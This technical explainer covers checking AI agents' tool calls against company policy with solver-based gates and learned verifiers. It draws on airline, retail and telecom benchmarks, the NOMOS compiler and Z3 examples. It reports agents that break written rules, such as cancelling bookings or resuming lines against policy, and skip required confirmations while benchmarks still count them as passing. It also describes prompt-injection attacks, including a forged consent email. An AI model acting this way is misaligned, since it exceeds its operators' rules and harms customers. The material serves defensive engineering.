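# Verifying that LLM agent tool calls comply with policies: solver-based and learned checks

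## How a tool call is checked before it runs

Policy verification for tool calls means checking, before an AI agent acts, whether the written rules of the organisation that runs it permit the action. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that a surrounding program has connected to tools, which are functions that, for example, look up a booking, send a payment or delete a file. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Some calls only read information, while write calls change something outside the conversation. An airline or a bank will usually have rules, called its policy, on when anyone may make such changes on its behalf.

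Engineers have built two kinds of check that test whether a tool call complies with policy before it runs. A solver-based check translates the policy into logic and evaluates each call against it, while a learned check uses a trained model to assess compliance.

### The agent loop and the gate

An agent runs in a loop. After the user writes a message, the program sends the model the conversation so far, a description of the tools and usually the policy text. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call. If it returns a call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses this loop and puts the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation.

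Suppose an airline's policy lets its LLM agent cancel a booking only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the customer has flown none of the flights. (These rules are invented for illustration, though the airline policy in τ-bench also has a 24-hour limit, on basic economy tickets.) A customer who booked at 9:00 on Monday asks to cancel at 16:00 on Tuesday, 31 hours later. The agent should look up the booking, notice that the limit has passed and decline. If it instead proposes `cancel_reservation` with the correct booking number, the call is well formed, and a tool that doesn't check these rules will run it. Some tools have their own checks. In τ-bench, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but the agent fills in the number of bags to charge for, and no code compares that number with the policy's baggage allowance.

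A gate is a component between the proposed call and the function. It receives the function's name and arguments and the facts the rules depend on, which here are the time of booking and the status of each flight. If the gate allows the call, the function runs. If the gate blocks it, the program can send the model a refusal with a reason, so that the agent can explain the refusal to the customer or propose something else. Many gates use default deny, which blocks a call unless a rule permits it.

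It matters that the check happens before the tool call runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under attack in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* and found that those built on two common frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused it. A monitor that reads the transcript afterwards would find the violation only after the harm was done, for example after money had been transferred.

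### Why a policy in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to apply a policy is to put it in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. This makes violations less likely, but nothing blocks a violating call before it reaches the tool. The model can still produce one because it samples each call from a probability distribution, and the policy text is only one of many influences on that distribution.

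An agent can break a policy often even when the policy is in its system prompt. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on airline tasks with the policy in its system prompt and no gate, using an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Of its 353 write calls, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one of the policy clauses they had encoded. Under a more permissive reading of the user-confirmation clause, the share was 36.8%. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger but older model, did worse, at 86.9%.

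*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can violate a policy even without confusion or bad instructions in the conversation. Agents in the study processed queues of ten items, such as stale files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for instance because of an active legal hold. Two versions of the queue differed only in the third item. In one version it was an ordinary file. In the other it resembled the seventh item, but the legal department had lifted its hold, so deleting it was correct. All 13 models violated the policy at item seven more often in the second version. In the worst case, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%.

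The prompts in those queues did not state the rule, so the agent had to infer it from the item's record. A second experiment is therefore more informative about written policies. Tian and colleagues used a simulated telecom help desk with its own policy, and added a rule that the agent may not lift the suspension of a phone line after the contract has ended. Nemotron made the forbidden change in 18 of 384 runs after an ordinary permitted change, and in 237 of 384 after it had correctly lifted a different suspension. The three other models they ran there showed much smaller increases (the smallest was from 2 to 19 of 768 runs).

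Editing the history gave some idea of the cause. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier deletion with a skip, the agent became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and reduced it more than restating the rule did wherever the researchers compared the two. The models apparently have the rule available but fail to apply it to the case at hand, so a sterner prompt may not fix the problem. In the airline example, an agent that has just correctly cancelled a three-hour-old booking could become more likely to cancel the 31-hour-old one.

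All 13 models are open-weight and small enough to run on one graphics card, and the study does not measure the largest commercial models. The least affected model lost only 0.3 points. But even a low violation rate offers little protection against repeated requests. At a constant 5% chance per request, at least one violation is more likely than not after fourteen independent attempts. Tian and colleagues tested this by sending the same forbidden request ten times, each in a fresh session. Nemotron violated the policy at least once in about 18% of cases without the look-alike and in about 75% with it.

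### Two families of check

A formal check decides whether a call may run by applying rules with exact semantics. A person or a language model first translates the policy into conditions such as "hours since booking ≤ 24 and flights flown = 0", and the gate then evaluates them on the facts, so the same facts always give the same verdict. Some systems query a solver on every call. Others, as Yu and colleagues describe the field, use a program verifier once, before deployment, to prove that generated guard code meets a contract, and then run the code as ordinary software. Yu and colleagues' own gate uses no prover or solver at any stage. A compiler compares the candidate rules with the tool descriptions, discards or repairs the defective ones, and leaves a set of plain conditions to evaluate. A "solver-based check" is a formal check that uses a solver or a verifier built on one.

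A learned check uses a trained model to judge whether a tool call complies with the policy. The model may be a guard classifier, trained to label an agent's action or its whole history as compliant or violating. *StepGuard* (2026) places a model of this type directly before tool execution. The model may instead be an LLM verifier, a general language model that receives the policy and the dialogue and judges the proposed call. Both types can work from ordinary language, so they can attempt rules that nobody has reduced to database fields, such as an instruction to make exceptions for bereaved passengers. However, their verdicts are estimates and may change when the same situation is described differently. A formal check may also depend on a language model for one of its facts, such as whether the customer actually agreed.

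### What an SMT solver returns

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3, takes a list of formulas over numbers, strings and other types and checks whether any values make them all true. If such values exist, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) and can supply them. If no such values exist, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable). On hard problems, it may return "unknown" instead.

For the late cancellation, the formulas would encode that 31 hours have passed, that the customer has flown no flights, and that both rules hold. These cannot all be true, so the result is UNSAT. The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that conflict on their own. Here the core is "31 hours have passed" and "at most 24 hours have passed", which a gate can turn into a reason for the refusal. If the customer had written after seven hours, the result would be SAT.

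A solver is unnecessary for comparing two known numbers, such as 31 and 24, but becomes useful when some values are unspecified. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes the gate so that it allows a cancellation if the booking is recent *or* no flight has been flown. With both facts left unspecified, the solver can check whether the gate ever allows a call that breaks a rule. It returns SAT with a counterexample, such as a booking 31 hours old with no flights flown. Once the programmer changes "or" to "and", the solver returns UNSAT, which amounts to a proof that no booking can pass the gate in breach of the two rules. The meaning of UNSAT therefore depends on the formulas. A call should be blocked if UNSAT is the result for formulas stating that it complies, whereas UNSAT for formulas describing a violation means that the violation cannot occur.

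### Misses and false blocks

Whatever happens inside a gate, each of its decisions has one of four outcomes.

| | The gate allows the call | The gate blocks the call |
|---|---|---|
| **The call violates the policy** | Miss: the agent cancels a booking 31 hours old | Correct block |
| **The call complies** | Correct pass: the agent cancels an unflown booking 7 hours old | False block: the customer cannot cancel, though the rules permit it |

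The miss rate is the share of violating calls that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant calls that it blocks. Either rate alone is not very informative, because a gate that blocks every call has a miss rate of zero.

How often violations occur also matters. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 write calls, 50 of which violate policy, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 4%. The gate misses 5 violations and blocks the other 45, but it also blocks 38 of the 950 compliant calls, so nearly half of its 83 refusals are mistakes. The 66.3% reported by Yu and colleagues is the share of all write calls that violated policy without any gate, so it is neither a miss rate nor a false-block rate. That share falls to 36.8% under a different reading of one clause. Miss and false-block rates could also change with the reading, because both depend on someone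 first deciding which calls violate the policy.

### The test beds

Most published measurements come from a few simulated environments that score the outcome of a whole task. These scores don't directly show how often a check wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked a call, so readers usually have to infer both error rates or find a study that labelled individual calls.

τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, developed from τ-bench, simulates customer service. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot read, and the agent has tools, a database and a written policy. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, the last drawn from 2,285 that a program generated. In telecom the simulated customer has tools too and can, say, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent suggests it.

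Scoring is based mainly on the final state. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run in airline or retail succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has told the customer the required information. In telecom, success depends only on tests of the end state, such as whether the phone has service. When Yao and colleagues introduced this method, they acknowledged that an agent can still pass after violating the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The final database does not show whether the agent followed rules about how to reach a result. The score also cannot distinguish a task that failed because a gate wrongly blocked a call from one that failed because the model made a mistake.

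The simulated customers also make errors. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12% for the older retail simulator, compared with 16% and 6% for telecom. Some tasks were also faulty. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included community fixes to the existing domains in the benchmark's successor, τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. Scores from before and after that release may therefore not be comparable.

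The family's best-known contribution is a measure of reliability, pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 0.8, pass^2 is 6/10 and pass^4 is only 1/5. The more familiar pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is already 1 at k = 2. For a service that handles the same request thousands of times, pass^k is the relevant one. It inherits the blind spots of the score beneath it, though, and an agent that skips the confirmation every time can have a perfect pass^k.

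*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It combines 97 user tasks across four environments (office work, Slack, travel and banking) with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. After the agent runs, ordinary code inspects the environment to check whether the attacker's email was sent or the money was moved. The designers avoided using an LLM as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

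AgentDojo reports three scores: the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. A low attack success rate can simply reflect a weak agent, since models that fail at ordinary tasks often fail at the attacker's task too. An agent can also comply with a policy while carrying out an attacker's instruction. Suppose a hidden instruction in a hotel's email leads the airline agent to cancel a three-hour-old booking with no flights flown. The call satisfies both of the airline's rules, so a policy check would be correct to pass it, even though AgentDojo would count the attack as successful. To block the call, a gate would need another rule, such as requiring that the customer asked for the cancellation.

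DTap, the platform of Chen and colleagues, is a larger and harsher test of the same ability. It imitates more than 50 real services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, across 14 domains. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks: 2,806 that are harmless, 1,998 in which a third party plants instructions, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. The researchers drew the attack goals from more than 60 actual policies and regulations. One attack targets rules that depend on consent by planting a forged email thread in which the user seems to have approved a release of confidential data. Under third-party attack, success rates ranged from 17.7% for the agent framework OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's ADK with Gemini-3-Pro.

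Like AgentDojo, DTap inspects the final state and reports attack success alongside success on harmless tasks. It counts an attack only if the goal is fully achieved, so it misses forbidden write calls made during failed attacks. The attacks are also a fixed set, which an automated attacker refined against a surrogate agent (running GPT-5.1 in the published example) before they were replayed against every other agent. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but a gate that stops all of these attacks has not been tested against an attacker who knows about the gate.

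## Translating a written policy into formal rules

A formal check applies its rules exactly as written, including any mistakes made in translating them from the policy. If the translation of the airline's policy leaves out the clause about flown flights, the gate will let the agent cancel flown bookings every time, and a solver cannot detect the omission.

Translations can go wrong in several ways. The rules may have invalid syntax that no solver can read, or they may omit clauses of the policy. A rule may be looser than its clause and permit calls that the policy forbids, or it may be too strict and, in the worst case, block the call that would satisfy it. Invalid syntax is the least dangerous of these errors because the program that loads the rules reports it. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which concerns translating logic problems for solvers, follows the usual practice of separately measuring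 how often the generated program runs and how often a program that runs gives the correct answer. Company policies usually lack the answer keys that logic problems have, so most of the effort has gone into finding substitutes.

### Four attempts at one airline policy

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) tried four ways to translate the 1,242-word airline policy of τ²-bench into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. They wanted an encoding with variables for the facts and the call's arguments, types for categories such as membership tier, and assertions that tie these to conditions such as "this cancellation is allowed". For each tool, a domain expert specifies which variables the gate must fill in and which condition must hold.

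They first prompted a language model to write the SMT-LIB directly, using the published Proof-of-Thought framework, and ran the result in Z3. This consistently failed. The output had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.

Next they returned Z3's error messages to the model so it could repair its output. The repaired version was valid SMT-LIB of 50 to 60 lines, but it lacked many essential constraints. This isn't surprising, because Z3 reports an error for an undefined symbol but not for a missing constraint, and it would accept even an empty file.

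Winston and colleagues then used Automated Reasoning checks, a tool in Amazon's Bedrock service that extracts formal rules from documents. It produced around 600 lines, which a language model judge estimated covered around 95% of the policy. Many rules were still too loose. The cancellation rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not prohibit later ones, so the solver let forbidden cancellations through. A person who reads "you may cancel within 24 hours" understands "and not afterwards", and they attribute much of the looseness to exclusions left unstated in this way. The 24-hour clause was in the encoding but did not restrict anything, so a high coverage score may guarantee little.

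For the final version, they combined the Bedrock tool with custom prompts that stressed tight constraints, then defined missing variables, added timestamp conversions and simplified declarations by hand. They also ran the benchmark to find rules that were too loose and repaired them. This affects how to interpret their results, because they later evaluated the gate on the same benchmark. A company with a new policy would have no benchmark to debug against, and its translation might well be worse.

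Winston and colleagues do not report error counts for the four designs or how long the manual tuning took. They describe the translation of one policy, done with 2026 tools by people who knew what to look for. They conclude that checking a translation for completeness requires manual review.

### Amazon's tool and its 99% figure

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built the Bedrock tool to check chatbot answers, for example about employee benefits or mortgage eligibility. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, and the tool extracts variables and logical rules. It also generates a "fidelity report", which scores coverage and accuracy and links each rule to the sentences it came from. The customer then tests the rules on generated scenarios, and uses question-and-answer pairs to test whether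 a language model maps ordinary text onto the right variables. The method comes from Bayless, Buliani and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). According to *VERAFI* (2025), which applies it to financial agents, each rule also has a plain-language version, so reviewers don't have to read the formal one in SMT-LIB.

When the tool became generally available, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". This figure is the vendor's upper bound for judging a chatbot's answers against a policy that is already in formal form. It does not measure how faithfully the tool extracts rules from a document, so it does not conflict with the loose rules that Winston and colleagues found.

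According to the AWS documentation, rules may not extract cleanly from documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the tool may call the claim valid. The tool returns findings but never blocks anything, so developers who want blocking have to build it themselves.

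AWS has since automated more of the testing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced automatic generation of test questions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced one process that revises a policy until it passes its tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer. The first process relies on the tests to expose errors. Suppose the tests for the airline include a seven-hour-old booking that the agent may cancel, but no booking older than a day. The loose cancellation rule passes, so the process leaves it unchanged. To expose the error, someone has to think to add a test with the 31-hour-old booking.

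### The NOMOS compiler

Yu and colleagues' compiler, NOMOS, treats whatever the language model extracts as untrusted input and restricts what the model can write. Each rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards, a type and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while the condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until the condition holds. Conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed", come from a fixed vocabulary of 34 entries across the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench.

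People write this vocabulary once per domain, with code to evaluate each condition. They also prepare a table of the tools that can change each condition from unmet to met, and another of the arguments each condition uses. So the compilation is automatic only after a fair amount of manual preparation, and a clause that matches nothing in the vocabulary cannot become a rule.

The compiler then makes four passes over a policy:

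1. Parse splits the document into clauses and records the section of each. This is ordinary code.
2. Extract is the only pass that uses a language model (Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters). For each clause the model states what to block and when. It can only write "block when" followed by a condition, and the compiler works out from the condition whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. When the researchers let an earlier version write rules freely, some came out inverted and blocked exactly the permitted case. The model processes the policy five times, because its output varies even at the most deterministic setting.
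3. Resolve compares each candidate rule with the tool descriptions and the two tables, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. It then merges duplicates and keeps the rules that appeared in a majority of the five runs.
4. Materialize writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file, so they also apply to hand-edited rules.

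The model produced 79 candidates in the airline domain and 53 in retail. The table shows how many candidates had each defect and what happened to the rest. The columns do not add up to the totals because repaired candidates stay in the pool.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Demands user confirmation for read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
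| Reads an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on a condition that no tool in the domain can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Guards every tool and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| **Structural defects in total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Appears in too few of the five runs | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates another candidate | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules is deduplication, since five runs over the same text mostly yield the same rules. The more important figure is the share of candidates with a structural defect, 36.7% or 13.2%. All the candidates referred to real tools and would have loaded without error, so simple syntax checking would not have caught these defects.

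The effect of a defect depends on how the gate treats missing values. On τ²-bench, a rule that reads an argument the tool lacks would block that tool permanently. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, the equivalent rule never fires, so the tool appears protected but isn't. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, attackers reached their goal in 15 of 105 cases through tools that such rules were supposed to guard. The compiler's repair replaced the condition with a broader one that the tool's arguments could trigger, and no attack succeeded. But the broader condition was stricter than the original clause, and the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

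A larger model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the only available comparison suggests that the checks would still be necessary. Yu and colleagues used a commercial frontier model to extract the airline rules, at a cost of $1.02. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool did not take. Another required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. The gate would have refused every call if it had not dropped that rule on loading.

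### A rule that blocks its own remedy

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a candidate rule that blocks all tools while the user is not authenticated. This seems a reasonable paraphrase of the clause.

Suppose the gate enforces this rule and a customer gives an email address. The agent correctly proposes `find_user_id_by_email`, but the gate blocks the call because the customer is not yet authenticated and the tool is on the rule's list. The same rule blocks `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the only other tool that could authenticate the customer. The customer therefore stays unauthenticated for the rest of the conversation, and the agent can never call any tool.

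The compiler finds this by comparing T, the set of tools that the rule guards, with E, the set of tools that can satisfy its condition. Here E contains the two lookup tools, and both are also in T. The compiler replaces T with T \ E, which is T without the members of E. The repaired rule still blocks cancellations, returns and other calls until the customer is authenticated, but it allows the two lookups.

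An SMT solver would not necessarily reveal the problem. The original rule contains no contradiction, because it permits everything for an authenticated customer, but no sequence of calls leads to authentication. For the same reason, the list comparison catches only deadlocks within a single rule. If two rules each guard the tool that the other depends on, each rule passes on its own. Yu and colleagues wrote such a two-rule file with their own vocabulary, and it loaded without an error.

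### What ships without the checks

To measure how much the Resolve pass contributes, the researchers drew a fresh set of candidates (69 for airline and 46 for retail) and compiled the same set repeatedly with different checks switched off. They then counted the rules that could never work because they deadlock, no tool can satisfy them, or they read an argument their tool lacks.

The compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules with every check on, and all of them could work. With every check off, 8 of its 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules were inoperable. One of the retail failures was the authentication deadlock, which on its own would have made every conversation fail. Switching off single checks caused smaller failures of the expected kind. For instance, 3 of 10 airline rules were inoperable without the check on arguments, and without the check on confirmation rules,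 the agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

The zero in the fully checked version is expected of any correct implementation, because the definition of "inoperable" lists almost the same defects that the compiler removes. The 8 of 14 and 3 of 5 are more informative. They indicate that a developer who sends a model's rules straight to a gate should expect most of them to be broken, at least with an extractor of this size. The ablation does not measure whether the working rules are correct.

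### Replaying old conversations

Some wrong rules have no structural defect. The telecom policy of τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only situation in which the agent should send them. The rule names a real tool and a condition that can change, and it passed every check in the Resolve pass.

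Yu and colleagues caught errors in the compiled rules by replaying recorded conversations. They ran the rules on each tool call in transcripts of the agent working without a gate, to see which calls the rules would have refused. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they computed the share of calls refused in conversations where the agent completed its task. They flag any pairing where that share is at least 90%, because a rule that refuses nearly everything in successful conversations is probably wrong.

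The inverted rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The condition made sense there because the agent should not resume a line while the bill is unpaid. The right repair was therefore to remove the condition from payment requests only. About half of the successful telecom conversations included a payment request, so the error would have disrupted many of them.

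The replay takes almost no extra work because it needs no new tests or model calls. But it has caught only one faulty rule, in the domain the researchers used for development, and they chose the 90% threshold with that case in mind. In airline and retail, the replay flagged nothing. The closest was the confirmation rule for new bookings, which refused 5 of 6 calls, largely because the gate requires a new confirmation for each change and the ungated agent often made several changes after a single confirmation. The replay also needs transcripts of successful conversations, which a company launching a new agent may not have. And it can't detect rules that are too loose, because it only flags rules that refuse too many calls.

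### Generated tests, second translations and labelled cases

Tests that include violations can check for rules that are too loose as well as rules that are too strict. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolGuard, a system that translates a policy into program code, with a separate guard for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model writes examples of compliant and violating calls, and the system turns these into tests and regenerates each guard until the tests pass. The result is then scored on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

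The hand-written tests are more convincing than those in the repair loop, where models write both the guards and the tests. If a model misreads "within 24 hours of booking" as "within 24 hours of departure", it could easily write a wrong guard and a wrong test that the guard passes. The guards also have no access to the conversation, according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes an LLM verifier and uses ToolGuard as its nearest comparison. They therefore cannot enforce a clause that requires the customer's explicit confirmation.

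Another approach is to translate the text twice and compare the results. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this to build benchmarks, but the technique would also work for gates. From a section of a procedural manual, a language model generates a concrete task and a list of checks on the agent's sequence of tool calls, such as "call A must come before call B". Separately, it generates a model of the procedure, which states each tool's preconditions (what must be true before the call) and effects (what the call changes). Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the procedure model disagree.

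The search goes in both directions. In the forward direction, Z3 looks for a sequence that satisfies

checks ∧ effects ∧ rules for other tools ∧ ¬preconditions,

meaning that it passes all the checks but uses some tool before its preconditions are met. Suppose the checks for a hardware order require the agent to assign a warehouse picker, but not to look up the stock first, while the procedure allows the assignment only after a lookup. Z3 will return a sequence that assigns the picker immediately. Either the checks are too loose or the procedure is too strict, and a language model decides which one to repair. In the backward direction, Z3 takes one check at a time and looks for a sequence that the procedure allows and that violates only this check. If it finds one, the check may be too strict.

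Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks across six domains and kept 285, or about 40%. The share kept ranged from 57 of 80 for the τ²-bench airline policy to 43 of 164 for a cabin safety manual of more than 16,000 words. People could have resolved more of the conflicts, but the researchers left them unreviewed. One model (GPT-5.4) wrote both versions, so it could have made the same mistake in both. The researchers inspected every task that passed and found no instance of this, although they removed a few tasks for other reasons. That is encouraging, but they checked their own work, and they say the method does not certify compliance with the original document.

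Two related methods also use agreement as evidence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a legal provision into logic, translate it back into English, formalise that English again, and use a formal tool to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the procedure tries to locate the faulty step and repair it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) formalises medical device requirements several times independently and treats disagreement as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. This may be the most useful outcome for a policy author, because if a model formalises a sentence in two different ways, employees probably read it in different ways too.

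The most direct test is to run the translated rules on cases with known answers. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) did this for a language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. They had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, write ten rules for a household robot. The prompt included three example rules and a tenth of the dangerous scenarios, and they tested the rules on the rest. They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. On the usual definitions, 95.56% of the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, and the rules stopped 70.96% of all dangerous actions, for a miss rate of about 29%. But elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would put the miss rate below 5%. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the figures are best taken as rough.

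A model that writes rules from examples can make some too loose and others too strict within the same rule set. One rule was meant to keep unheatable objects off the stove, but it did not cover a kettle filled with wine. When told to prevent harm from poured liquids, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The rules for an agent that runs code stopped 87.26% of the risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Neither kind of error would show up as a structural defect. Writing rules from examples also requires someone to label the cases first, which means deciding what the policy requires in each.

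### Whether the rule means what the clause means

All of these methods compare the formal rule with something other than the clause: the tool descriptions, old transcripts, generated tests, a second translation or a set of labels. They can't compare it with the clause directly because the clause is in English and has no formal meaning. Agreement makes it more likely that the translation is faithful, but can't prove it.

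In the airline rules of Yu and colleagues, the compiler turned a ban on modifying basic economy flights into a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for any basic economy booking. The rule passed the structural checks, won the majority vote and stayed below the replay's threshold. But the same tool also changes the cabin class, and another clause lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. The researchers found four refusals in their sample that were wrong for this reason. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so the two rule sets agreed perfectly when compared. A frontier model used as a second judge caught the error in three of the cases and misread the clause in the fourth.

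Errors that make a rule too permissive can also go undetected. For AgentDojo's travel tasks, the researchers wrote a policy that lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule, so the gate allowed an attacker's calendar event. When the same model compiled the same policy another time, it included a condition that would have blocked the event.

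Omissions are even harder to find, because there is no rule to inspect. The compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The retail rules, for instance, did not cover where a refund may go. Some policy sentences may be impossible to formalise, but a missing rule does not show whether that was the reason or the model overlooked the sentence.

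Sometimes a policy has no single correct translation. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change to the booking database. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the policy doesn't say whether that covers all three. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each change, while the frontier judge accepted one for the whole list. The airline would have to decide which interpretation it wants. To do that, it needs someone who knows the policy to read each formal rule next to the sentence it came from. Both NOMOS and the AWS tool show the two together.

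## Checking a single call with an SMT solver

Once the policy is written in SMT-LIB, a gate can send each proposed call to an SMT solver together with the facts of the case. Winston and colleagues used Z3 to build such a gate for the airline policy of τ²-bench. The solver's reasoning is exact, but the question "is this call permitted?" can be turned into formulas in more than one way, and the choice determines what happens when a rule is too loose or a fact is missing.

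### From proposed call to verdict

The translated policy is a fixed file, the same for every call. Each tool also has the domain expert's list of variables and required condition, called its validation schema. For cancellations at the invented airline, the variables would be the hours since booking and the number of flights flown, and the condition would be "cancellation allowed". When the agent proposes a call, the gate goes through these steps:

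1. The gate intercepts the call and fetches the schema for that tool.
2. A language model fills in the schema's variables from the call's arguments and from what the agent has observed, such as the result of a booking lookup.
3. The gate appends these values to the policy file as assertions. It also asserts the permission condition, as if the call were allowed.
4. Z3 checks whether all the assertions can be true together.
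5. If the result is SAT, the tool runs. If it is UNSAT, the gate blocks the call and sends the agent the unsatisfiable core. The agent can then try again, at most three times.

The gate therefore still needs a language model at runtime, but only to supply values, not to judge compliance. If the model gives 13 hours instead of 31, Z3 will reach the wrong verdict even though its derivation is valid.

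### The cancellation rule in SMT-LIB

In SMT-LIB, the invented airline's two cancellation rules (at most 24 hours since booking, no flights flown) could look like this:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const flown Int)
(declare-const cancel_allowed Bool)

(assert (! (= cancel_allowed
              (and (<= hours 24) (= flown 0)))
           :named cancellation_rule))
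```

SMT-LIB puts the operator before its operands, so `(<= hours 24)` means hours ≤ 24. An equals sign between two true-or-false expressions means "if and only if". The annotation `:named` gives an assertion a label, which the solver needs for reporting a core. For the customer who asks to cancel after 31 hours, the gate would append:

```
(assert (! (= hours 31) :named hours_fact))
(assert (! (= flown 0) :named flown_fact))
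(assert (! cancel_allowed :named permission))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

This is easy to solve by hand. The last assertion makes `cancel_allowed` true. The cancellation rule then requires both `hours` ≤ 24 and `flown` = 0. But `hours` is 31, so the first condition fails. Every variable already has a value, so there are no other values to try, and the result is UNSAT. If `hours` were 7 instead, all four assertions would hold and the result would be SAT.

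The conflict involves `cancellation_rule`, `hours_fact` and `permission`, and these three labels are the smallest possible core. The core does not include `flown_fact`, because the cancellation would be too late no matter how many flights the customer had flown.

### "If" is not "only if"

Suppose the translation contains this rule instead:

```
(assert (=> (and (<= hours 24) (= flown 0))
            cancel_allowed))
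```

The arrow `=>` means "if … then". At 31 hours the condition is false, and an implication with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion, so the rule does not restrict `cancel_allowed`. The gate asserts that the cancellation is allowed. Nothing contradicts this, so the result is SAT and the agent cancels the booking.

The rule can never block anything, because making `cancel_allowed` true satisfies the implication whatever the facts are. Winston and colleagues found this flaw in the rules they extracted with Amazon's Bedrock tool. If the rule uses "if and only if" instead, the solver correctly returns UNSAT for the late cancellation.

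The documentation partly explains why the tool produces such rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises writing most rules in if-then form. One of its example rules makes an employee eligible for parental leave if they work full-time and have been employed for more than 12 months, but it doesn't make anyone else ineligible.

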